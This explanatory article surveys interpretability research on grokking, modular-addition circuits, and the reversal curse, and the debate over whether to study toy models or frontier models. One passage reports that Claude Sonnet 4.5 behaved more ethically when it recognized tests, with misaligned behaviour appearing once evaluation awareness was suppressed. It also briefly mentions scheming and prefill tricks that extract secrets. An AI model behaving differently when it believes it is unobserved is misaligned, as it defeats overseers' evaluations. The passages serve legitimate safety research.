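# Effects found first in toy neural networks and the search for them in large models

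## What toy-first discoveries are

A toy-first discovery is an effect or mechanism that researchers found in a toy model before anyone had seen it in a large one. A toy model is a small neural network trained on a simple, usually synthetic task so that researchers can study it completely. The best-known example is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early, does no better than guessing on unseen examples for a long time, and then becomes accurate on those too as training continues. A team at OpenAI reported grokking in January 2022. Other researchers have since worked out how toy networks add numbers, and have searched large language models for the same arithmetic and the same late jump in accuracy. The results are mixed, and most come from openly available models of up to tens of billions of parameters, not from the strongest systems. Researchers disagree about how much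 effort toy models deserve given these results.

### Training, testing and the transformer

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network's outputs come closer to the right answers on a set of examples, called the training data. Researchers hold back other examples, called test data or validation data, to check whether the network also handles inputs it was not trained on. An epoch is one full pass through the training data.

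The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and it is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A network that does well on the training data but badly on the test data has overfitted, and in the extreme case it has only memorized its examples. Weight decay is a common countermeasure that steadily shrinks all the weights during training, so a large weight persists only if it keeps lowering the loss.

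Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single symbols, and its embedding turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Attention heads then move information between token positions, while MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, blocks of simple artificial neurons) transform the vector at each position separately. The last stage produces the logits, one score for every possible output, and the output with the highest score is the network's prediction. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum, in which each head or MLP reads from a shared vector and adds its result back in. The paper analyzes transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, whereas GPT-3, a large language model of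 that time, has 96 layers and uses both attention heads and MLPs.

Language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This is usually single-pass pretraining, meaning that the model trains on most of the text about once. One consequence, as Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) note in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, is that the loss on a passage can already be low before training reaches it, because the model can predict it by combining what it has learned from other text. Toy networks instead train on a few thousand examples for thousands of epochs.

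### The first grokking experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network could complete a table from some of its cells. Each table showed a binary operation, a rule such as addition that turns two inputs into one output. Rows stood for the first input, columns for the second, and each cell held the result. Most tables used arithmetic modulo 97, where counting returns to 0 after 96. Others showed the result of applying one rearrangement of five objects after another. The team trained the network on a random selection of cells and held out the rest, a set-up they compare to a Sudoku.

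Every cell became a short equation of five tokens, "a ∘ b = c". Each number was an arbitrary symbol, with no digits and no order, so nothing in the input showed that 5 is next to 6. Any structure the network learned had to come from how the symbols combined in the training equations. The network was a transformer with two layers, vectors of 128 numbers, four attention heads and about 400,000 parameters outside the embedding. One graphics processor was enough to repeat an experiment quickly.

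The run that made the effect famous used division modulo 97. Without division by zero, the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 cells, and the team trained the network on half of them. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. With the team's usual batches of 512 equations, a million steps is more than 100,000 epochs. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell. Engineers normally stop training at about the point where overfitting sets in, so anyone who had inspected the curves at step 50,000 would have had good reason to stop the run. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the team had let its networks train for so long by accident. The effect's name, grokking, comes from Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange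 Land*, where to grok something, as Communications of the ACM explains, is to understand it so deeply that one almost merges with it.

The length of the delay depends heavily on the share of the table in the training data. With a large share, accuracy on the held-out cells rises almost together with accuracy on the training cells, and there is hardly any grokking. The delay appears near the smallest share from which the network can still generalize. For the rearrangements of five objects, this was about 25 to 30% of the table, and there Power and colleagues found that removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. The time needed to fit the training cells hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and the network still reached 100% accuracy in the end. Within a certain range, less data therefore meant a longer wait rather than the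 worse final result it brings in most of machine learning. On some tables the network never generalized within the allotted steps. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorized the training cells, even when they made up 95% of the table.

The team also compared ways of helping the network to generalize, including added noise, different learning rates (the size of each weight change) and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives. Yet the famous division run used no weight decay, because the team wanted to show how late generalization can begin. So grokking doesn't require weight decay, although Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did not see grokking in their own networks without weight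 decay or a similar restraint.

In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained over a thousand tiny networks to tell whether the first three digits of a thirty-digit string of 0s and 1s contain an odd number of 1s. With too little weight decay, the networks never got past memorizing. With more, they memorized first and generalized later, which is grokking. With still more, they generalized straight away, and beyond that they learned nothing. Grokking therefore depends on particular conditions, and seeing it in small networks doesn't guarantee that a large model's training meets them.

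### From small to large, and from large to small

Some researchers started small deliberately. Elhage and colleagues set out to find simple patterns in the simplest transformers and apply them to bigger ones later. In two-layer models they found induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by locating its earlier occurrence and copying what followed. This is a toy-first discovery because they found the effect before anyone knew whether large models contained anything like it. In the large-to-small loop, researchers instead notice an effect in large models, reproduce and explain it in small ones, and check the explanation on large ones. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman, Liu and colleagues began with failures that other teams had met in very large training runs. In one of these, the scores inside the attention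 heads of a 22-billion-parameter image model grew until each head put practically all its weight on a single position. Wortsman and colleagues produced the same failure in small transformers by raising the learning rate, and found that the remedy from the large runs worked there too. They then fitted a curve to the growth of the scores with model size and used it to predict that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would break down at a learning rate of 0.01, which it did when they trained it. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) takes a similar approach to attention sinks, the tendency of many heads in language models to put much of their attention on the first token. The study reproduces the effect in transformers of one to three layers and then applies the explanation to pretrained models.

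Not all small networks are toys in the sense used here. Developers routinely use small models to test decisions, such as which mix of texts to train on, before they commit to a large model. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls this practice ubiquitous but warns that its results are not always reliable. Such a model is a smaller version of the large one and trains on the same sort of text, as the small transformers of Wortsman and colleagues did. A modular-addition network differs from a language model in its task and data as well as its size, so inferences from one to the other can go wrong in more ways.

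### Two grades of counterpart

An effect in a large model is a counterpart of a toy finding if it resembles that finding. In a behavioural counterpart, the large model appears to do the same thing as the toy model, judging by its outputs or training curves. In a mechanistic counterpart, it also does so through the same kind of internal computation.

A single toy network is enough to show that behaviour alone does not establish mechanism. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs as training data. Early in training, the network gets every training pair right by memorizing the answers. After 40,000 epochs it still gets them all right, but it now computes the sums with a general procedure built on sines and cosines. A researcher can tell the two stages apart only by testing unseen pairs or looking inside the network.

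A language model whose training curves look like grokking may be undergoing the process that produces grokking in toy networks, or it may be learning many skills at different times for unrelated reasons. To show that the toy mechanism has a counterpart in the language model, researchers have to identify the circuit, the set of components that produces the behaviour, and then change or remove those components to see whether the behaviour changes as the toy explanation predicts.

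Researchers can disagree about what counts as the same mechanism in two models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, requires at least that components in both models perform the same function. Components can also match in their position in the network, when they appear during training, how they connect to other components, and which region of the weights or internal states they occupy. They may match in some of these respects but not others. Trott studied attention heads that focus on the preceding token in language models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs for each size. The heads emerged at around step 1,000 in all four sizes, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied much more than their timing.

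Whether two networks count as using the same algorithm also depends on the level of description, as a dispute over modular addition shows. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) concluded that networks with perfect accuracy on the same sums can use different algorithms, depending on small changes in their design. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argued in reply that these are variants of one more abstract algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) went further and denied that the networks differ in the way claimed. Its researchers examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each supposed type, and found that their internal representations had nearly identical shapes. Specialists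 disagree about this even for networks with a single layer of attention, so a claim that a language model "adds the same way" has to specify which features should match.

Views on toy-first research differ over whether the effects occur at scale, whether the mechanisms behind them do, and whether toy work is worth the effort. Experiments on large models can answer much of the first two questions. The third also depends on what a toy model is for. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) likens simple, solvable models to the hydrogen atom, which physicists study to gain intuition about much broader classes of system. *Position* (2026) objects that theorists often rely on stylized models that differ from frontier systems, the most capable models of their time.

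## Three views on where research effort should go

Researchers on all sides accept that toy models can be useful, but they disagree about where the next researcher, or the next year of work, would do the most good. The argument intensified in December 2025 among specialists in mechanistic interpretability, who explain a network's behaviour by examining its weights and internal states. Some would start with frontier models, some would start with toy models, and others work on small models but take their questions from large ones.

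### Start from frontier models

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113. By 2025 Nanda led a team at Google DeepMind that had hoped to reverse-engineer large networks almost completely, recovering their algorithms from their weights, but the team then changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported disappointment with the progress of such work, including their own. They urged other researchers to join them on problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) turns out well. Their argument for starting from frontier models has five premises.

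1. The research should help AGI go well and should pay off within about ten years. AGI may arrive in two to five years, so work that would be ready by then deserves extra weight.
2. Researchers easily fool themselves about their own progress, so every project needs an objective test.
3. Frontier models now show behaviour that matters for safety and that earlier models did not show, such as hints of scheming or an awareness of being tested.
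4. Toy models and tiny language models are so artificial, and so far from frontier models, that an investigation can easily end up studying quirks that will not generalize.
5. Curiosity already draws many researchers to basic science, so one more researcher will probably add more by taking up a practical problem.

The team would want quick feedback even if the dates in the first premise were wrong and AGI were twenty years away, because it expects long-term progress to break down into shorter steps that researchers can test one at a time.

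The objective test is a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the researcher's real goal, which the team calls the project's North Star. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researcher that they had moved closer to that goal. Success on a bad one can be misleading. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do well on its benchmark but miss strategic deception.

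The team's main example comes from Anthropic's existing tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognized one. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to awareness of being evaluated. When the group subtracted this vector, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the vector might also carry concepts related to misalignment and so cause some of the behaviour itself, but doubts that this happened.

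This example matters to the dispute over toy models because of its timing. People had theorized for years about models that behave differently under evaluation, but the team knows of no observation before 2025 beyond minor cases. Researchers who wanted to study the real behaviour needed a model capable enough to show it. Nanda's talk on the change of direction, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, also began with case studies, which he described as influential in the team's thinking.

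This approach still leaves room for curiosity, but a researcher who wants to explore should begin in a "robustly useful setting", one that resembles important aspects of future systems and looks promising from several points of view. The team's examples include models that reason at length before answering, deception and other worrying behaviour in deployed models, and the question of whether models have goals or beliefs. The team explicitly excludes toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to have some flaw). It grants that great projects can come from these settings but holds them to a higher standard, requiring a convincing North Star and proxy task from the start.

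The team also sets a time limit on exploration. It aims for two weeks, which it admits is aggressive, and accepts that the right period depends on the resources the experiments need. When the time is up, the researcher looks for a proxy task that could confirm the findings, and moves on if there is none. One extension is acceptable. The task can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention, as long as the prediction isn't stated purely in interpretability terms. By this standard, someone who has decoded a modular-addition network would still need to make a prediction about a model that people use.

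One project that the team supervised illustrates this procedure. Two researchers, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, compared a reasoning model, token by token, with the base model it was built from. The two models' predictions differed sharply in only a few places, mainly at the start of sentences where the reasoning model backtracked, such as those beginning with "Wait". When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well on its own, which suggested that it could already backtrack but was poor at timing it. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The project began out of curiosity, and the researchers added a proxy task later.

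The team also argues that when a model differs greatly from future systems, most insights into it have no direct use and are mainly valuable for showing which methods of investigation work. Its experience with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal states into readable parts, pushed it further towards proxy tasks. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time workers were applying interpretability to concrete safety problems in this spirit.

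#### Casper's criticism of toy problems

Stephen Casper criticised toy problems before the DeepMind team did, in the sixth post of a series on interpretability for engineers. Casper argued that mechanistic interpretability had been relatively unproductive because researchers relied on toy models and tasks, picked favourable examples and failed to scale their work. Casper objected in particular to tasks that a person could solve by writing a simple program. Modular addition is one such task. A researcher studying a network that does it already knows several ways to compute the answer and can look for each of them, whereas nobody has a short program for most of what a language model does. Casper also set two public challenges asking others to explain small networks, then described both as completely toy and wrote that future challenges should not be.

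This view rests on a particular idea of what interpretability is for. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Casper agreed with the host, Daniel Filan, that its purpose is roughly to find and fix bugs in models, including insidious ones that other methods might miss. Casper put less emphasis on basic discoveries about networks, but said that engineers benefit from theoretical and exploratory work all the time, if indirectly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, makes a similar complaint but puts more faith in theory. It argues that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques and products, and recommends looking for them in problems that really matter. It warns that researchers who choose only toy problems are hoping someone else will put their methods to more important use.

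#### What the DeepMind team concedes

The most obvious objection to the team's programme is that basic science may have heavier tails, meaning that most projects yield little but a few yield so much that they outweigh the rest. Strict time limits might then cut off the projects that matter most. "We think this might be true!" the team writes. Its members disagree about how much priority curiosity-driven work deserves, but they agree that some fraction of the field should do it. They also call full reverse-engineering one bet among several and do not want it to stop. Their recommendation is about the marginal researcher, and it rests on their impression, which they find hard to check, that most of the field already prefers basic science.

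The team also concedes that someone who expects AGI to be very different from today's language models has more reason to favour the foundational science of deep learning. But it argues that if the first truly dangerous systems come soon, they will probably look somewhat like current models, and that nobody can easily tell which foundational results would carry over.

The DeepMind team's praise for Lindsey's group further complicates the advice. That group of five often explores a question for weeks without a fixed target and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. In one project, led by Christina Lu, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is before they found a direction in the model's internal state that seemed to correspond to it. The DeepMind team attributes this success to good judgement and to early access to new frontier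 models, where almost any exploration is likely to find something. It doesn't expect many readers to have those advantages.

One commenter objected to excluding artificial settings for a different reason. The commenter argued that future systems will differ so much from current ones that a problem built to resemble a future danger may be a better proxy than any naturally occurring problem today. For instance, forcing the opening words of a model's answer is now a good way to make it reveal secrets, but a more capable model may recognize the trick, and researchers could train a current model to recognize it too. Someone replied in the thread that constructed settings are acceptable for testing one narrow effect that researchers expect in future models, but not for exploring freely in the hope of finding something useful, which is how researchers have often used toy models.

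### Start from toys

Nanda had earlier argued for the opposite starting point, toy language models, which are transformers of one or two layers that learn from ordinary text just as larger models do. In a one-layer model, each neuron's output adds directly to the logits and no later component uses it, so a researcher can read off which words the neuron makes more or less likely. A deep model has many more steps between input and output where complications can build up. Much of the argument also applies to networks trained on synthetic tasks such as modular addition, which Nanda called "interpretability on easy mode". These tasks are simpler still, because the network has only one thing to learn and the researcher knows exactly how the data was generated and what the best solution is.

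Nanda expected two benefits from studying toy models. The first was finding circuits that recur in larger models. The leading example was induction heads, which Nanda and others went on to find in every model they examined. The second was practice in reverse-engineering, which teaches researchers which concepts help and which tools fail. Nanda was less sure of this benefit because some techniques that work well in toy models seem to work less well in large ones. Nanda guessed that the lessons carry over often enough to justify a significant amount of exploration, along with careful tests of how far they carry over, and thought it would also be instructive to learn that they don't. In an interview, Nanda also criticized researchers who write detailed proposals about toy models without a step to check the result in a real language model.

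Supporters of toy research, basic science and full reverse-engineering have added to this case since. Put together at its strongest, it runs as follows.

1. In a toy model, researchers can aim to explain everything and can compare their explanation with a known right answer. No one can yet do this for a large model.
2. Training tends to lead networks of different sizes to similar solutions, so some of the circuits in small networks will recur in large ones.
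3. Where a circuit does not recur, the work of explaining it still gives researchers concepts and methods that they can use elsewhere.
4. The most important discoveries are nearly impossible to justify in advance by their uses, so a rule that demands an early payoff will reject some of them.
5. AGI may look very different from current models, and general principles will outlast facts about any one generation of models.

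The second premise matters most for anyone interested in toy findings for their own sake. If every network solved a task in its own way, an exact account of one small transformer would apply only to that transformer.

A reader who defended toy problems against Casper relied more on the third premise and on cost. Toy problems don't require a large budget, are quick to repeat, and can isolate one part of a difficulty that a realistic problem would present all at once. They also let researchers improve a new method before it has to compete with established ones. The reader argued that a method that fails to scale can be dropped with little loss. Another reader, replying to Nanda's interview, suggested that toy models may even show features that current language models lack but that more advanced systems may later have.

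#### The objection from breakthroughs

The fourth premise comes from a comment on the DeepMind post by Richard, who works on a theory of agency. Richard argued that thinking in terms of impact, comparative advantage and a ten-year payoff, as the post does, steers people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Richard asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world, then trying to do so before they had the theory, and finally considering only plans likely to work within ten years.

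Further down the thread, Richard distinguished an engineering approach to AI safety, in which researchers look for measures that help, from a scientific one, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. If the scientific approach works, people will know that it does before they have to depend on it. Richard wanted more scientific work and counted mechanistic interpretability among the few parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good. One opponent replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven the development of AI itself, and with it the dangers that safety researchers are trying to reduce.

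David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, made a related case at a workshop that same month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) describes how lens-makers in Venice around 1600 sold spectacles, and how the telescope soon proved useful for spotting distant ships. In Bau's account, Galileo had no practical reason to point one at the sky, so he could not have justified in advance the observations that revealed Jupiter's moons. When a reader objected that Galileo had been pursuing the great astronomical question of the day, Bau agreed and added to the text that Copernicus's theory had shaped Galileo's curiosity.

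Richard and Bau both defend curiosity, but curiosity does not have to lead to toy models. Bau's examples of the scientific spirit include work on how GPT stores facts. Their argument favors toy networks only when combined with the first premise, that small systems are where curious researchers can find complete answers.

#### The defence of full understanding

Within days of the DeepMind post, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should still try to understand neural networks fully, the goal that the DeepMind team had given up. Gao expects a mechanistic account of a model to help answer questions that its behaviour alone cannot settle, such as whether it is scheming, much as a debugger helps a programmer. A programmer who adds print statements to faulty code learns a little from each run and can build up a misleading picture,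 while a debugger exposes many wrong assumptions at once. Gao's other reason is the fifth premise. A safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, but people who know why it works are more likely to see which changes would break it.

Gao also argues that ambitious work can be tested objectively. Researchers can replace a model's internal states with states predicted from their explanation and measure how much performance drops. They can also remove everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these tests, and Gao takes this to mean that there is plenty of progress left to measure. The DeepMind team would instead judge reverse-engineering like any other method, by its results on useful tasks.

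Gao cites smaller circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain a simple behaviour of a language model, and they did not try to explain the MLPs. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity using about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. Gao notes that the comparison is not quite fair, because the team trained new models from scratch to be easier to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an existing model. Gao guesses that the methods could be extended to existing models.

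The method cannot scale to frontier models, but Gao thinks it could produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model of 2018. In Gao's plan, researchers would then study that model to learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2, and continue to larger models. Recurring patterns would make each step easier. One commenter wanted to start with even smaller models, fully understanding those with one layer before moving to two layers and then four. Gao concedes that full understanding might not be possible, but defends the attempt as a big risk that would be very valuable if it succeeded. Another commenter doubted that any person could keep in mind all the detail that a large model learns from the world, and asked how a more modest version of the goal would differ from the pragmatic programme.

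### Let large models choose the question

In the large-to-small loop, researchers start with an effect they have already seen in large models, so they don't have to ask whether a toy finding also occurs at scale. Wortsman and colleagues studied training failures in this order. Research on a flaw called the reversal curse followed the same order and shows each step more clearly.

The first step was an observation in large models. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that a language model that learns "A is B" in training often cannot answer a question that runs from B to A. GPT-4, a frontier model at the time, could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity child when given the parent in only 33%. It could say, for example, that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Because famous people appear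 in so many texts, the team also trained models further on invented facts, such as one that named a fictitious composer and then a fictitious piece of music. When asked who had composed the piece, the models gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. They could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the failure came from how training stores facts, not from a general inability to see that the two sentences mean the same thing.

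The second step was to reproduce the effect in a model simple enough to analyse with mathematics. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the "Reversal Curse" via Training Dynamics*, did this for a stripped-down relative of the one-layer transformer. The idea is easiest to see if each name is a single token and the whole network is a table of weights, where W(x, y) is the weight from input token x to output token y. Given x, the network assigns y the probability

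p(y | x) = exp W(x, y) / Σ_z exp W(x, z),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs z. To learn "A is B", training lowers the loss −log p(B | A), and the only weights in this expression are those that start from A. The slope of the loss is p(B | A) − 1 for the weight W(A, B), which is negative, and p(y | A) for every other weight out of A, which is positive. Training moves each weight against its slope. It therefore raises W(A, B) and lowers its competitors.

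Answering the reversed question depends on the weight W(B, A), which does not appear in the loss, so its gradient is zero and training does not change it. The probability of A given B therefore stays at its starting value, however often the network is trained on "A is B". A network that had to use the same weight in both directions would not have this problem, but ordinary language models have no such constraint. Zhu and colleagues derived a similar asymmetry for one-layer transformers under certain assumptions and ran experiments on transformers with several layers.

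The third step is to test a prediction in larger models. If the explanation is right, more examples in the same order should not help, while examples in the reverse order should. Berglund and colleagues had already found that adding rephrased versions of the facts did not remove the curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained language models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, and these models did far better on reversed questions. The models' behaviour agrees with the toy explanation, but this does not show that the weights of a large model have the same simple asymmetry.

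With this example in view, the case for the loop needs four premises.

1. When an effect is already visible in large models, nobody has to wonder whether it occurs there.
2. Large models are expensive to train and hard to analyse. Researchers can train small ones many times, change one condition at a time, and sometimes solve them exactly.
3. A small model explains a large one only if it preserves the conditions that produce the effect, so its explanation must make a prediction that researchers then check at scale.
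4. Effects that appear across many systems deserve explanation first, and a peculiarity of one small network can wait.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, April 2026) supports the second and fourth premises, though it does not argue for the loop itself. It is about a future theory of how networks learn, which Simon and colleagues call learning mechanics and expect to resemble branches of physics. They give five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging. One is solvable models, which they liken to the hydrogen atom, and another is universal phenomena, which are behaviours that many different systems share. Universal phenomena help researchers decide what needs explaining, and Simon and colleagues observe that they have become more common as practitioners have built larger models and settled on similar methods.

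In their historical examples, working technology also came before theory. Engineers built steam engines before physicists developed thermodynamics, which went on to explain much more than engines, and aeroplanes built by trial and error helped to motivate aerodynamics. They see deep learning as being at a similar stage, a successful technology that still lacks a scientific theory. They want the finished theory to reduce the trial and error in choosing training settings and to provide firmer foundations for AI safety. They point out that researchers can already tune some settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one.

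Simon and colleagues want less detail than Gao does. They compare a theory that described everything to a map as large as the world. They would leave the close study of individual mechanisms to interpretability, which they liken to biology and their own work to physics. They also want the theory to be explicit about where it stops working. They expect a theory of realistic deep learning to break down in many cases that are small, handcrafted or otherwise special, and they accept this in exchange for a simple account of the cases they care about. By this standard, a theory could describe the training of language models well and still fail to explain grokking in a small, handcrafted case such as a two-layer transformer that completes a table modulo 97. A perfect explanation of grokking in that network might also reveal little about language models.

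Simon and colleagues differ from both other camps. They value small systems more than the DeepMind team does, because exact solutions build intuition that is hard to get from experiments on frontier models. But unlike someone who starts from toys, they would not treat every clean result in a small network as a clue to something general. The loop also has a drawback, because researchers who wait for questions to come from work on large models will miss effects that no one has yet noticed in them. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads because they studied small transformers without waiting for such a question.

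The premises lead to different expectations about whether findings from toy networks will hold in large models. The table lists these expectations, worded more sharply than most of the people involved have put them.

| Evidence | Start from frontier models | Start from toys | Let large models choose the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects found first in toy models | Most are absent from large models, or too altered to be useful | Many recur, with the same core mechanism under added complications | Results are uneven, and an effect recurs where the large model meets the conditions that produced it in the toy |
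| How language models add | By methods that the toy circuit would not have led anyone to expect | With recognizable parts of the toy circuit | With parts of the toy circuit only where the model represents and learns numbers in a similar way |
| Grokking in language-model training | Absent, or a superficial resemblance in the training curves | Present, for the same reasons as in toy networks | Present mainly where training resembles the toy runs, for example through repeated data |
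| Methods developed on toy models | They often fail on frontier models, and simpler methods do as well | They carry over, or failures show how to improve them | They carry over when researchers apply them to an effect already seen at scale |
| Effects found first in large models | Researchers learn most by studying them there directly | Small models help, but many important effects will come to light in small models first | Small models yield explanations whose predictions hold in large ones |
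| What would count most against the view | Toy findings that repeatedly lead to useful results on frontier models | Well-understood toy circuits that repeatedly have no counterpart in large models | Small-model explanations that repeatedly fail when researchers test them at scale |

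## How a small transformer does modular addition

Nanda and colleagues analyzed a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It reads three tokens, "a b =", and outputs the sum of a and b modulo 113 at the equals sign. They found that it places the numbers around a circle and adds them as angles.

### Adding on a clock face

A clock adds modulo 12 in the same way. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a meeting that starts at 10, lasts three hours and ends at 1. Each hour is 30° of the dial, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is 1 o'clock.

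A network can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. Ten o'clock becomes (0.5, −0.87) and 3 o'clock becomes (0, 1). The angle-addition identities then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

With x = 300° and y = 90°, the cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and the sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°. To find the answer, the network scores each hour by the cosine of the angle between it and 30°. One o'clock scores highest, at 1. Its neighbours, 12 and 2 o'clock, score 0.87, and 7 o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

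For a general modulus p, let w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which is the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2, … goes round the circle before it returns to its starting point. The algorithm has three steps.

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values together and combine the products into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
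3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The third step does not need to multiply inputs again, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each candidate c, which the network can store as weights. When p is prime, the score reaches its maximum of 1 only if c is the correct sum. Nanda and colleagues call this procedure Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues later named it the Clock algorithm. A Fourier feature is a direction in a network's internal state along which the value varies as the sine or cosine of a number, like the directions in the first step.

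### Why the network needs several frequencies

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours at frequency 1 are about 3° apart. An answer that is off by one scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so it would have to multiply the scores by almost 2,000 to make the right answer even twenty times as likely as its neighbour. Weight decay penalises the large weights this would require.

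At frequency 35, the same neighbour is 112° away and scores about −0.37. But a higher frequency only changes which wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. A 12-hour clock shows the same effect. At frequency 5, each hour is a turn of 150°, so adjacent hours are far apart, but hours that differ by five are only 30° apart.

| Distance from the right hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
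| Score at frequency 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score at frequency 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Sum of the two | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Either frequency alone puts the right hour 0.13 above the next highest. Their sum puts it 1 above, because the waves reinforce each other at the right hour and partly cancel elsewhere.

The network trained by Nanda and colleagues scores each possible answer by adding waves at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At each frequency, the right answer scores 1. Frequency 14 barely separates it from a wrong answer that differs by 8, which scores 0.998, but frequency 35 gives that same wrong answer −0.990. If all five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total, and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which differs from it by 16, would score about 2.6.

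When p is prime, those five frequencies have no inherent advantage over the others, because multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant keeps all the sums correct and only exchanges one frequency for another. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four frequencies chosen at random for modulus 113 have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer above every wrong one by more than a tenth of the top score. The researchers also found that networks rarely use a single frequency, and do so only at extreme training settings.

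### How attention and the MLP multiply

The second step is the hard one for a neural network, because most of its operations are weighted sums and the identities call for products. Attention offers one way to multiply. A head's output is the information it collects from each token, multiplied by the attention it pays to that token. In this network each head divides its attention between a and b, and the share that goes to a is roughly

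0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb)),

where α and β are constants for that head. This formula explains 98 to 99% of the variation in each head's attention. If the information the head collects is also made of sines and cosines at the same frequency, its output contains the products that the identities need.

Two of the four heads work like this, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The remaining two have nearly opposite attention patterns, so that together they pass on a strengthened copy of the embeddings at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that these two heads compensate for it.

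The MLP must supply the products at the other frequencies. Its neurons use ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Because of this bend at zero, a neuron's output is not just a sum of its inputs and can contain product terms. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula made of sines, cosines and their products at one frequency. Each of these neurons also affects the logits almost entirely through waves of that frequency, so the network runs five nearly separate calculations and adds the results.

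### The evidence for the circuit

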